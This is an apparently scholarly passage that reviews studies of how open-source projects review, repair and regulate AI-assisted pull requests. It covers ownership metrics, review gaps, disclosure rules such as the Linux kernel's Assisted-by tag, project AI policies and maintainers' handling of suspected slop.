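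The same thing can happen at the centre of a project. A maintainer who has agents write most of the code may end up with a share of 95%. In the Windows results, a high share was associated with fewer bugs, but she may know the code less well than someone who wrote 60% of it by hand. The studies of Windows, Qt and the other projects can't show whether their results hold for code written by agents, because people wrote nearly all the code they examined.

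Being a non-owner has also become a weaker sign that a contributor is still learning the code, because someone using an AI tool may become an owner without learning it.

Labelling AI-generated code would not reliably correct these measures. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* that developers may emphasise, hide or blur the AI's part in a change, depending on how they expect others to react.

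Gao and colleagues propose that each project publish a file of rules for AI-authored contributions. Contributors would submit each change with a package that sets out its risks, the evidence for it and a person's confirmation. In a test with 15 reviewers, they identified the exact risk category in 37 of 38 cases with these materials and in 15 of 37 without them. The packages made the information easier to find, but because agents can prepare them too, the test doesn't show that contributors understood their changes.

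Two other measures depend less on who wrote the code. Ownership declared in a CODEOWNERS file, which Lulla and colleagues studied, means the same thing whether a person or an agent wrote the code. A person's share of reviews remains useful if they do the reviewing themselves.

A more direct measure of accountability would be how often contributors return to repair their own changes. Researchers could find this in a repository's history, but it would take a lot of work because developers don't always say which bug a change fixes. Foucault and colleagues had to identify the fixes by hand for this reason.

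## Repository data on who submits and who reviews AI-assisted changes

Since 2025, researchers have been able to study AI-assisted changes directly, because many coding agents leave a recognisable mark on the pull requests they help produce. Most of this work uses AIDev, a public collection of such pull requests from GitHub. Its most detailed part holds 33,596 pull requests from repositories that more than 100 users have starred, or bookmarked. OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code helped produce them between December 2024 and July 2025. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the data are better evidence of how projects treat AI-assisted changes than of how good the code is today.

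### How much review AI-assisted changes get

*On Autopilot?*, the study of non-owners cited earlier, added a human baseline to AIDev by collecting the other pull requests that people had opened in the same repositories over the same periods. Removing bots left 174,567 "human-only" pull requests from 2,134 repositories.

To measure ownership, they went back to the moment just before each repository's first AI-co-authored pull request and used Git's record of who last changed each line. The ownership of contributor *i* is

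Cᵢ = Σⱼ (lᵢⱼ / lⱼ)

where lᵢⱼ is the number of lines in file *j* that the contributor last changed, lⱼ is the total number of lines in that file, and the sum covers every file that Git can trace. If Ana wrote all of a 10-line file in the calendar library and 100 lines of a 1,000-line file, her score is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. A short file counts as much as a long one, which affects how owners rank against each other. It doesn't affect who is a non-owner, because one surviving line is enough for a score above zero.

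By this measure, non-owners submitted most pull requests of both kinds in these projects, with only a small gap between the AI-assisted ones (67.5%) and the human-only ones (61.0%).

The difference in review is much larger. The table covers only merged pull requests, and "no human feedback" means that no person other than the author commented on or reviewed the change, though AI bots may have.

| Merged pull requests | Number | No human feedback | Reviews per change | Average time to merge |
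|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted, top half of owners | 4,953 | 61% | 0.62 | 1.03 days |
| AI-assisted, lower half of owners | 692 | 58% | 0.03 | 0.62 days |
| AI-assisted, non-owners | 13,618 | 87% | 0.15 | 0.18 days |
| Human-only, top half of owners | 54,261 | 15% | 4.98 | 2.32 days |
| Human-only, lower half of owners | 5,385 | 23% | 4.76 | 1.82 days |
| Human-only, non-owners | 80,396 | 23% | 5.52 | 3.68 days |

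The figure for non-owners alone is 87%, compared with 23% for human-only changes. The paper's abstract instead gives "approximately 80%" for non-owners, which matches the figure for all merged AI-assisted changes (79%).

Projects also merged more of the AI-assisted changes from non-owners (85%) than from owners (73%). Human-only changes followed the usual order, with 78% merged for non-owners and 90% for the top half of owners. It would be strange for projects to trust AI-generated code more when it came from someone they didn't know.

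### Were the non-owners strangers?

Most merged agent pull requests probably came from people with write access to the repository. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the submitter also merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. On GitHub, only someone with write access can merge a pull request, and people rather than agents seem to have merged nearly all of these changes.

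Since they used the same part of AIDev, their figures can be combined into a rough estimate for non-owners. The counts in *On Autopilot?* add up to 24,014 merged agent pull requests, and 77.5% of that is about 18,600. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026), another study of agent pull requests, found that automated accounts performed only 0.24% of merges, so nearly all of the 18,600 must be among the 19,263 merged changes that came from a person's account. That leaves about 700 that somebody else merged. Even if all 700 came from non-owners, the non-owners merged about 95% of their own changes.

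If this is right, the 87% figure mainly reflects people with write access who merged AI-generated code without waiting for anyone else to review it. That is still a failure of monitoring, but a project can fix it by requiring a second person's approval, while keeping newcomers out would help very little.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) shows the same pattern in 2,019 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code around June 2026. Authors had merged 95% of them themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Many were in the authors' own repositories. But even among merged changes whose authors GitHub publicly labeled as outsiders, 94% had been merged by their authors, so the label must miss many people with write access.

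It is unclear why so many people with write access owned no code. One likely reason is that *On Autopilot?* measured ownership only once per repository, so someone who joined a week after the first AI-assisted pull request counted as a non-owner however much code they wrote later. In a young repository that used agents almost from the start, this could apply to nearly everyone.

Aliases are another possible reason. Developers often use several names or email addresses, and the researchers didn't link them. A founder whose commits carry an unrecognised address would count as a non-owner of their own project. A few such people could greatly affect the results because the pull requests are concentrated in a small share of repositories. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that 404 of AIDev's 2,807 more popular repositories received 83% of the agent pull requests.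 The AI-assisted pull requests also came from only 1,797 people, so non-owners must have submitted at least about nine each on average, which is more than passing contributors usually submit.

Late joiners and aliases also affect the human-only figures, and probably help explain why 61% of human-only changes came from non-owners. They therefore explain more about who the non-owners were than about why their AI-assisted changes got so little review.

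So far, only weak evidence supports the researchers' own suggestion that AI-assisted changes may be easier tasks that need less checking. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) compared the most active fifth of developers with everyone else. The less active group spread its agent use evenly over bug fixes, new features, documentation and tests, while the most active developers concentrated on documentation and tests. The less active group was also more likely to merge agent changes without running any automatic checks. In Russo's comparison, agent and human pull requests both changed a median of three files, and the agent ones changed somewhat more lines.

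Differences between repositories probably explain more. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of AIDev's agent pull requests had no review. In repositories where they could also sample human pull requests, only 29% of agent pull requests had no review, compared with 35% of human ones. Their counts imply that a person reviewed about 30% of agent pull requests and 31% of human ones in those repositories. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Duma and colleagues counted reviews by AI tools, used a smaller human sample and included agents that post from their own accounts. A developer who comments on a pull request they asked Devin to open counts as a reviewer, but a developer who uses Codex usually submits the change under their own name, so the same comment would count as the author's.

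Even in repositories that receive both agent and human pull requests, Russo found that 9.6% of the agent ones were merged within two minutes without a comment or review, compared with 2.9% of the human ones. This supports the idea that people check AI-assisted changes less, though the gap is far smaller than the one between 87% and 23%.

To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to record who merged each change, link each author's accounts, and recalculate the author's ownership as of the day they submitted the change. They could then compare AI-assisted and human-only changes of the same type and size within each repository. If the review gap disappears when they exclude changes that authors merged themselves, self-merging explains it. If it persists among authors who had no write access at the time, projects are merging outsiders' code without review. The public data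 don't reliably show who had write access, so some projects would have to supply that information.

### One-time contributors in 294 projects

People who contribute once and leave are closer to the strangers maintainers worry about. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* studied these one-time contributors, defined as people who had submitted exactly one pull request or issue (a bug report or request) to a repository. It used 1.2 million pull requests from 2023 to 2025, drawn from 294 active repositories with at least 5,000 stars. The study fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, projected it into 2025 and compared the projection with the actual figures.

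| Compared with the projection for 2025 | Pull requests submitted | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| All contributors | +6.80% | −1.06% |
| Recurring contributors | +6.91% | −3.45% |
| One-time contributors | +5.84% | −18.18% |

The share of one-time contributors' pull requests that projects merged fell by about nine percentage points, from roughly half to roughly 40%. The 294 repositories together received about 520 more pull requests a week than projected. Only 25 of these came from one-time contributors, or about one extra per repository every 12 weeks, and the rest came from people who had contributed more than once.

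This only partly fits the submission model. The chance of merging fell, but a 6% rise is far smaller than the jump from 100 to 290 submissions in the invented example. The data may end too early to show a larger rise. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) cites these results and also dates the start of the surge to mid-2025, but in its own data on pull requests that maintainers had labelled as slop, the peak came in May 2026.

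The study also can't show that AI caused the fall, because it has no data on who used AI. Any other change in 2025, such as maintainers becoming more suspicious of strangers, would look the same in the results. As a check, the researchers tested for an effect as if the change had happened in January 2024. They found no false effect on pull requests overall but did find one on issues, so their results for issues are less reliable. They ran this check only on the overall figures, not on the 18% fall for one-time contributors.

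The separate projections are also slightly inconsistent. The share merged fell less for all contributors than for either group, which is hard to explain when the mix of the two groups barely changed. This suggests that the overall fall of 1% is quite uncertain. A fall of 18% is less likely to be an artifact of the method.

### Who repairs the code after merging

A contributor who is accountable for a change should return to fix it when it breaks. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 merged human ones in repositories with at least 500 stars. They looked for bug fixes that touched the same file within 30 days, then had human annotators and an AI judge decide whether each one repaired the earlier change. Of the agent changes, 23% had a possible fix but only 4.5% had a confirmed one.

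Over the same period, 3.7% of agent changes and 2.3% of human changes needed a confirmed fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The same agent opened 70% of the confirmed fixes to agent changes, and humans opened 27%. "The same agent" here means the same product, so if a maintainer uses Codex to repair a newcomer's broken Codex change, the fix counts as the agent's own. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the person who submitted the change came back to fix it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that developers fixed about half of their own bugs before coding agents were in use. There is no comparable figure yet for people who submit AI-assisted changes, or for the newcomers among them. Researchers could calculate one for Codex, Cursor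 and Claude Code, because these tools usually work through the developer's own account.

Studies that count every later edit to agent-written code, not only bug fixes, find that humans make most of these edits. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines in 215 repositories and found this with every counting method they used. They also describe a study by Sawada and colleagues in which humans did about 83% of the maintenance on files that agents had created. These results are compatible with agents opening most of the bug fixes, since many edits aren't bug fixes. Some of the "human" edits may also involve AI, because Codex rarely marks its commits.

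It is less certain how much extra repair agent code needs. Xia and Miller, in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), found that bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines after 180 days, compared with 2.7% of human-written ones. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab applied the same design to their own data, the result depended on how they identified bug fixes. Agent code probably does need more repair, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found this using a different method, but the difference looks modest.

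All these figures leave out faults that nobody has noticed. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 30 merged agent changes that were supposed to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made things slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program handled inputs that the tests didn't cover. All these changes came with a new or modified test, so a reviewer might well have thought them better supported than most.

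The repair data don't show whether more review before merging would have caught some of these problems. Across all repositories, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agent changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. Within a single repository, however, changes with more review activity were more likely to need a fix, perhaps because difficult changes tend to get more review and need more fixes.

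### AI tools as monitors

Projects already use AI tools to review a large share of changes. In AIDev, Duma and colleagues found that AI agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agent pull requests. Of the reviewed agent pull requests, 59% were reviewed only by AI tools and 10% only by people. AI tools were also the only reviewers for 53% of the reviewed human pull requests in the repositories the researchers compared. Of the comments people wrote on agent pull requests, 28% were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test.

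AI tools don't appear to have checked the changes that people left unread. In *On Autopilot?*, merged AI-assisted changes from non-owners received an average of 0.05 pieces of automated feedback each, or one for every 20 changes.

An AI reviewer adds to reviewer capacity only if it saves reviewers more time than they spend checking its comments. Baltes and colleagues point out that GitHub warns of false alarms and missed problems in its review tool, so a person has to verify each comment. An AI reviewer may also repeat the mistakes of the tool that wrote the code. Duma and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that AI reviewers can reduce manual work but can also produce more comments without making reviews quicker. In their survey paper on the burden of code review, Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more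 rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

Using AI to filter changes could save more time than using it to write comments. Suppose a project receives 100 changes, of which ten are worth merging. As in the earlier example, a first look takes a person 0.2 units of time and a full review takes 1. Without a filter, the project spends 20 units on first looks and 10 on full reviews. Suppose an AI tool then closes 72 of the 90 bad changes and mistakenly closes one of the good ones.

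| What people check | Reviewer time | Good changes lost |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 changes, with no AI filter | 30 units | 0 |
| Only the 27 changes that the tool leaves open | 14.4 units | 1 |
| Those 27 and every change that the tool closed | 30 units | 0 |

The tool saves nothing if a person has to check everything it closes. Checking one closure in ten would take only about 1.5 units and would give the project some idea of the tool's error rate, but it would usually miss the one good change.

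Baltes and colleagues similarly recommend using AI first for tasks whose results people can check quickly, such as grouping duplicate reports or comparing a contributor's claims with test results. They would let a tool act alone only after measurements in that project show an acceptable error rate, including how often it rejects useful work.

Maintainers are divided on using AI reviewers as a first filter. Of the 229 practitioners who answered the survey in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, 48% said they were likely to do so and 39% said they were unlikely to. Stricter automatic tests were more popular, at 73%. One maintainer told the researchers that "LLMs are very poor at detecting other LLMs", although a filter can detect that a change breaks something without identifying who wrote it.

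AI tools also fit poorly with Ostrom's principle that monitors should be accountable. A project can switch off a bad AI reviewer, but the threat of removal is no incentive for the tool to be careful because it has no standing to lose. The people who let it act have to answer for its mistakes.

*Collaborator or Assistant?* reports that people merged all but 0.24% of the merged changes. Automated accounts merged the other 54, and a person had completed a review first in 33 of them. A maintainer who merges a change because an AI reviewer found nothing wrong is as responsible for it as if they had read it themselves.

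It is harder to hold someone responsible when a tool closes a pull request, because no maintainer has put their name to the decision. A newcomer whose useful fix is closed this way may not know whom to ask, and may never try again. A project that lets a tool close pull requests should name a maintainer who can reopen them.

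## Studies of the rules that projects have written

Many projects now publish rules for contributors that try to settle, before review, who answers for an AI-assisted change. Most of these rules are very new. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found 92 files devoted entirely to AI rules among the 10,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. Projects created 84 of them in 2026 and eight in 2025.

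### Four overlapping surveys

In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) reported the first large count of AI policies. They searched the contribution guides of the 1,000 most-starred active repositories for AI terms and looked for separate AI policy files. After removing false matches, such as projects that mentioned AI only because they were building it, they had 118 policies. The search therefore found no AI policy in about seven in eight of these projects, though it would have missed many rules kept on a project's own website.

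Robles and German combined those 118 projects with a list of 106 that volunteers had compiled. Fifteen projects were on both lists, which left 209. An AI tool filled in a template for each project, and they checked every entry by hand. The two lists differ a lot. On the first, 69% of the policies allow AI, while 36% of those on the volunteers' list ban it. The volunteers were interested in the arguments over AI and deliberately included projects that reject it. The combined list is therefore useful for studying why projects ban AI, but not for estimating how often they do.

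Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban?*, started from the 800 most-starred repositories and found 37 projects with explicit rules as of February 2026. They then followed links from those rules to other projects' rules until further cases added nothing new, which brought the total to 67. Two researchers coded every case independently. Their agreement was 0.74 on each project's overall approach and 0.84 on its specific strategies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Following links is a sensible way to find rare documents, but it favours projects that cite one another and may have borrowed one another's wording.

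The latest survey, by Hora and colleagues, covers the 2,000 most-starred active repositories and 36 other well-known projects and organisations. Three researchers each classified a third of the policies. When two of them classified the same 30 policies, they agreed on 90% of the entries.

| Survey | Where the policies came from | Policies | Share that reject AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hora and Robbes | 1,000 most-starred repositories | 118 | 22% discourage it |
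| Robles and German | The same 118 and a volunteers' list | 209 | 20% ban it |
| Yang and colleagues | 800 most-starred repositories, then links | 67 | 21% mainly prohibit it |
| Hora and colleagues | 2,000 most-starred repositories and 36 additions | 281 | 15% forbid it for code |

The similar percentages confirm each other less than they seem to, because several surveys include many of the same projects. The researchers also classified policies differently. Hora and Robbes, for example, grouped the social network Mastodon, which said it did "not encourage" AI-assisted contributions, with projects that ban them outright. The fall from 22% to 15% could come from the new categories or the wider sample, so it is poor evidence that projects have relaxed their rules. It also does not support the idea that open-source projects are becoming less willing to accept AI.

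### Reasons for bans and conditions

Robles and German also recorded the reasons projects gave. They separated the 42 projects that ban AI from 34 that "regulate" it by accepting AI-assisted work under certain conditions.

| Reason | Among 42 that ban AI | Among 34 that regulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 34 | 30 |
| Quality and correctness | 33 | 34 |
| The contributor must understand the change | Not listed separately | 34 |
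| Copyright and licensing | 24 | 9 |
| Whether the contributor can honestly sign for the code | 15 | Not listed separately |
| Trust or conversation between people | 15 | 14 |
| Contributors' learning | 14 | 12 |
| Ethics, including labour and energy use | 8 | Not listed separately |
| Security | 3 | Not listed separately |

Both groups worry mainly about review time and quality. The unanimous demand for understanding is partly circular, because Robles and German define a project that regulates AI as one that accepts it only from people who understand their code.

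Copyright separates the groups more clearly. A contributor can understand every line of a change and still not know whether the model copied it from a program with an incompatible licence, so code ownership is not enough for a project worried about this. The emulator QEMU, one of the cases in Yang and colleagues, declines AI-generated code because the legal status of the output is unsettled.

Robles and German sorted the 42 bans by their main reason and found that 18 were about quality, 16 about legal uncertainty and eight about ethics. Better AI tools might persuade the projects concerned about quality to reconsider, and clearer law might persuade those concerned about legal uncertainty. Projects that object on ethical grounds would probably keep their bans either way. Projects that simply permit AI gave no reasons.

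Yang and colleagues found another approach in 13 of their 67 cases. These projects treat AI as irrelevant to the decision and apply their usual standards of quality and scope to everyone. The largest group, with 40 cases, accepts AI-assisted work but adds rules for it, mostly to make sure that a person is accountable.

### What contributors have to answer for

Projects most often address missing ownership by assigning responsibility at submission. In the survey by Hora and colleagues, 122 of the 281 policies (43%) make the human contributor responsible for the change, and none exempt the contributor from responsibility. More policies, 189 (67%), require substantial human work, such as reviewing, testing and understanding the code, and only nine explicitly allow less.

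In the Linux kernel, a contributor accepts "full responsibility" for a change by signing off. The current kernel documentation doesn't state how long this responsibility lasts or what the contributor must do after the merge. The expectation that authors will fix regressions comes from the general guide to the development process, which also applied to hand-written patches. The AI guide is much more detailed about what happens before submission. An AI tool that finds a bug must try to reproduce it, write and test a fix, and state what it couldn't check, and it must never send anything itself.

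LLVM's rule is about reviewers' time. The human author has to attest that a change is worth reviewing. This is a judgement about the change at submission, and a contributor can make it sincerely without planning to be involved in the project a year later.

The developers of uv, a tool for managing Python packages, write that contributors remain responsible for the code they publish and that maintainers are responsible for the code they "merge and release", according to the text that Hora and Robbes reproduce. CloudNativePG, which runs databases on the Kubernetes platform, instead holds the human contributor solely responsible. Yang and colleagues interpret rules like this as a continuing duty to explain, revise and stand behind a change. But their examples concern review, when maintainers can still refuse to merge, and maintainers have much less leverage over the contributor after the merge.

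Many projects also expect contributors to be able to explain their changes. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, expects them to be able to explain every line. Ghostty, a terminal program, expects them to do so without AI. To stop contributors from using AI to explain their changes, 78 of the 281 policies in the latest survey (28%) forbid AI-written comments and replies, including some from projects that welcome AI-written code.

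Robles and German point out that NumPy, SciPy and several other projects accept disclosed AI code but not AI-written bug reports. Tests can catch some bad code automatically, whereas a report of a bug that doesn't exist looks the same as a real one until somebody tries to reproduce it. Written explanations are also hard to verify by reading them. Maintainers want them in the contributor's own words because they are supposed to show what the contributor knows.

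### Disclosure, and the kernel's abandoned tag

Nearly half of the policies in the latest survey (137 of 281) require contributors to disclose that they used AI, but they differ on how. The Apache Kafka project, which develops a data-streaming system, asks for a line in the commit message and accepts one that lists the AI tool as co-author. The project behind the Python library Requests makes contributors remove such lines. A contributor who has learned one project's rule can therefore break another's by accident.

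The Linux kernel is the best-documented test of a disclosure rule. Kernel developers agreed on the rule at their 2025 Maintainers Summit, and Sasha Levin offered to write it down without promising to enforce it, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). An earlier version of the kernel documentation asked contributors to add the line "Assisted-by: LLM" to patches that an AI tool had helped write. The rule originally asked for the model's name as well, but Brauner (2026) removed that requirement as free advertising in the patch *coding-assistants*. The patch's covering message mentioned a maintainer who was deleting the tags before applying patches.

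By July 2026 some developers wanted to drop the tag. Jeff Layton, whose proposal Pinchart (2026) quotes, argued that not everyone followed the rule and that nobody had explained what the information was for. On the same mailing list, Hildenbrand (2026) complained that he couldn't tell from a missing tag whether a developer had used AI, or from a tag how they had used it. In an exchange with Stoakes (2026), Vlastimil Babka thought the rule was impossible to enforce, since a developer can deny using AI and, however obvious the signs, there is "no definite proof".

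A missing tag can be weak evidence that a patch was written without AI. Suppose, for illustration, that developers use AI for half of all patches but tag only a fifth of those. Out of 100 patches, 10 would be tagged and 90 untagged, and AI would have helped with 40 of the untagged ones. A reviewer who sees no tag should therefore lower the estimated chance of AI use only from 50% to 44%.

Levin himself proposed removing the requirement in October, when about 10% of recent commits carried the tag and developers believed real AI use was much higher. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports the argument that followed. Laurent Pinchart wanted to keep clear expectations in writing even if some people ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected rules about particular tools and said developers should understand what they are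 doing, whichever tools they use. The current AI guide no longer mentions the tag.

The kernel's maintainers still want to know how people make patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a summit report in which they ask for this information in the cover letter that accompanies a set of patches. They don't need it in the permanent change record. Disclosure in the cover letter helps a reviewer decide what to check, but LPAR objects that developers who later find a serious fault won't easily know whether AI wrote the code. That makes accountability harder after the merge, though the record was already a poor guide because most people left it blank.

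### How much a named person helps

Signing off gives a contributor a duty, but no stake in the project, knowledge of the code or reason to come back. If the newcomer with the leap-year fix signs off but doesn't answer when the fix breaks something a year later, the maintainers have to make the same repair as if nobody had signed.

Reviewers also learn little from the signature before they review a change. Ticking a box takes almost no effort, whether or not the statement is true, and that is far too little to separate good changes from poor ones in the earlier signalling example. A false statement harms the signer only if somebody catches it, and then mainly if the signer is a regular contributor.

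Requiring an explanation should do more, but a ban on AI-written replies is no easier to enforce than the kernel's tag. A live conversation would be harder to fake, but it would also take up the reviewer's time.

A named person is still better than none, because a reviewer can question that person and close the pull request if no sensible answer comes. The reviewer doesn't have to prove that the contributor used AI, only that the answer was inadequate. CloudNativePG's policy rules out "The AI generated it" as an answer because it would leave the maintainers to work out the rest. Projects also need a human signature for licensing.

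A visible rule can change what honest contributors do, which arguments about enforcement can overlook. Many kernel contributors left out the tag because they didn't know about it. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, made a related point when he defended the tag in the July debate. He said he could ask a developer about a suspicious patch, and if the developer lied, "that's on them". A lie gives maintainers a clearer reason to distrust someone than a careless patch does. By October, however, Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and favored removing the tag.

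The reply is convincing before the merge, when the contributor still wants something from the project, and for people who expect to contribute again. Once a stranger's change has been merged, uv's division of responsibility is more realistic, because the maintainers will have to answer for the code whatever the stranger has signed. They should therefore merge only what they are prepared to maintain.

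### Newcomers, penalties and a say in the rules

Ostrom's communities paid close attention to who was joining them. Written AI policies mostly don't. Robles and German found that only 17 of the 209 projects (8%) explicitly distinguish new contributors from regular ones, and they did so in different ways:

- Five let maintainers exempt people they trust from the AI rules.
- Six accept contributions only for issues that the project has already discussed or approved.
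- Six, including LLVM and Firefox, keep people from using AI on issues reserved for beginners.
- Three have stricter rules for people in mentoring programmes.
- Four, including the Linux kernel and curl, trust regular contributors more in practice but have no formal rule about it.

Some projects appear more than once. The last group has no written distinction, so the share with a formal rule is probably below 8%. The rules about beginners' issues have a different purpose from the screening Ostrom described. LLVM's developers don't need those issues fixed urgently and want newcomers to learn from them. An AI tool could close such an issue in minutes, but the project would lose a way to train a future reviewer.

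Treating everyone alike is simple and spares established developers the charge of exempting themselves. But it also applies the same sentence about responsibility to a maintainer of ten years and to someone who opened an account this morning. By contrast, Jaeger, a tool for tracing requests through software systems, limits how many pull requests a new contributor may have open at once, according to Yang and colleagues, which doesn't require judging anyone's honesty.

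None of the four surveys counted how many policies have penalties that rise with repeated offences. The nearest figures come from Hora and colleagues, who report each measure that projects list against AI slop as a share of the 188 measures they found. The right-hand column converts the counts into shares of all 281 policies, assuming that no policy was counted more than once for the same measure.

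| Measure | Policies | Share of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | 32% |
| Ban or block the contributor | 39 | 14% |
| Refuse contributions from autonomous agents | 26 | 9% |
| Restrict new or outside contributors | 9 | 3% |
| Require approval before a pull request | 6 | 2% |
| Limit the number of pull requests | 3 | 1% |
| Denounce the contributor publicly | 3 | 1% |

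At most 39 of the policies (14%) can therefore have a written scale of penalties that ends in a ban, and some of those 39 call for a ban on the first offense. curl's developers immediately ban anyone who submits a made-up security report. Others have a short scale. The developers of Oxc, a set of JavaScript tools, close low-quality AI submissions and ban people who keep sending them. The developers of the Python library pandas and of CPython, the main version of Python, also ban or block only repeat offenders.

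These two-step scales resemble Ostrom's fifth principle, but closing a bad pull request is hardly a penalty, since the contributor loses only a merge that he wasn't entitled to. Vitest, a testing tool, has a gentler version that takes its maintainers less work. They label a submission that seems fully automated, and it closes after three days unless a real person responds. The shortage of written scales is a less serious failing than it may seem, because long-lived Dutch, Spanish and English commons rarely wrote them down either, and maintainers may well warn people informally.

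Maintainers appear to have written most of the rules in the surveys. Yang and colleagues describe most of their material as written by maintainers or linked from the projects' own policies. No survey measured whether ordinary contributors had a say, as Ostrom's third principle requires. The kernel's process was fairly open. The policy began among maintainers at a summit, but Levin posted the first draft, *[PATCH] README*, for comment on a public mailing list, and developers were still arguing there a year later. At Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, more than 80 developers signed a petition for a ban after a member of its steering committee submitted 19,000 lines that he had generated with Claude Code.

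In both cases, the people who spoke up cared about the project. A passing contributor has little reason to join a debate about rules that will affect one pull request, and may not learn of the rules until a maintainer closes it. Half of the 92 separate policy files had changed at least once since their creation. Frequent revision fits Ostrom's idea that users should adapt their rules, but someone who read them six months ago may not know the current version.

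Ostrom's principle that rules should fit local conditions has had less influence. Robles and German found only one project, the database DuckDB, that states different expectations for bug fixes and new features. The distinction is sensible because a reviewer can often test whether a bug is fixed, but must judge whether the software should have a new feature. Nested rules are more common. Foundations and other umbrella groups have issued policies that cover many projects, and some projects link to these instead of writing their own.

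Projects write their own rules, but they also depend on the websites that host them, much as Ostrom's villages depended on governments. The host controls the interface that contributors use. The developers of the Zig language complained that GitHub's AI tool turned users' short bug reports into long ones with false details. They moved to another host, Codeberg, and expected fewer violations of their AI ban there.

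### A rule file that agents can read

Some rules now address AI tools directly. The maintainers of JabRef, a program for managing references, tell coding agents never to commit code without human review or submit changes automatically. Such instructions can stop a bad submission before it reaches anyone if the agent reads and follows them, but a contributor can choose an agent that ignores them.

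Gao and colleagues proposed a more complete version, the Agent Governance Manifest, in July 2026. They argue that instruction files help an agent find its way around a repository and provenance records show what an agent did, but neither lets a reviewer see whether a particular change has met the project's conditions. They examined 50 GitHub repositories, 23,237 pull requests and 19,884 issues, and found scattered AI rules but no project-wide system that connected them to review.

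The manifest is a file in the repository that sets out which parts of the code are risky, what evidence a change to each part needs, what a human must confirm and when a change is ready for review. In the calendar library, it might mark the date rules as high-risk and require a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The process would then run as follows:

1. The contributor's agent reads the manifest and finds that the leap-year fix touches a high-risk file.
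2. It prepares a package with the test results and a list of anything still missing.
3. The contributor checks the package and confirms it.
4. A maintainer sees whether the change meets the conditions for review, and then decides whether to accept it.

The 15 reviewers in the test described earlier also rated the support they got at 6.14 out of 7 with the manifest's materials and 3.27 without them. A separate group of 15 people used agents to prepare packages for 45 tasks. All 45 final packages described the change's status correctly, and 41 passed a strict format check.

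These are small tests of whether people can prepare and read the packages. They didn't measure whether reviewers made better decisions or spent less time on bad changes, and nobody in them was trying to cheat. The most promising part is the required evidence, because a program could rerun the leap-year test and reject the change if the test failed, before a maintainer looked at the change. The contributor's confirmation is weaker because it is another signature, which a person can give without reading the package that the agent prepared.

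## Repository data on how maintainers refuse suspected AI-generated changes

The most common measure in projects' written rules against AI slop is to close the pull request with little or no review. Raskin and colleagues examined what maintainers do in practice, using pull requests that the maintainers had marked as slop.

Researchers searched 10,000 popular, mature and active GitHub repositories for pull requests whose titles or labels contained the terms developers use for slop. One researcher read all 1,959 matches and removed 173 false ones, leaving 1,786 pull requests in 76 repositories. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, had 454 of these and Click, a Python library for command-line programs, had 291, which together made up 42% of the total. Most of the other repositories had fewer than five.

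The count is a lower bound because the search misses maintainers who use other words or who close a suspicious change without marking it, and some projects delete such pull requests. Seven disappeared between the search and the detailed reading. A flag records only a maintainer's opinion, so inexperienced people may have written some of these changes entirely by hand.

### Closed within hours

Projects closed 1,748 of the flagged pull requests (97.9%) without merging them. They merged 11, and 27 were still open. The median time to close one without merging it was 0.27 days, or about six and a half hours.

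The high share partly reflects how the sample was chosen, since a maintainer who calls a change slop has usually decided to refuse it. The speed isn't unusual. Raskin and colleagues compare their figures with an earlier study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools, in which projects merged about 85% and also typically decided within a day. The median flagged change, at one commit and two files, was no larger than the median change in that study, and two-thirds of the flagged changes were linked to an issue. Many of these contributors were therefore sending small changes for reported problems.

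Maintainers made 90% of the closures, bots made 5.9%, and the contributors who submitted the changes made the rest, so in most cases a person could answer for the refusal.

### Who admits to using AI

Authors disclosed AI use at the start in 13.9% of the flagged pull requests and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. Some of the other authors may not have used AI, but most of them probably did.

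Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, measured disclosure of AI use across all pull requests from January to September 2026. The median rate was 4.56% in eight scientific Python projects, all of which ask about AI use in their pull request forms, and 0.43% in quantum computing projects, where only three of the 11 forms ask. Asking may increase disclosure, but the rates varied more within each group than between the two.

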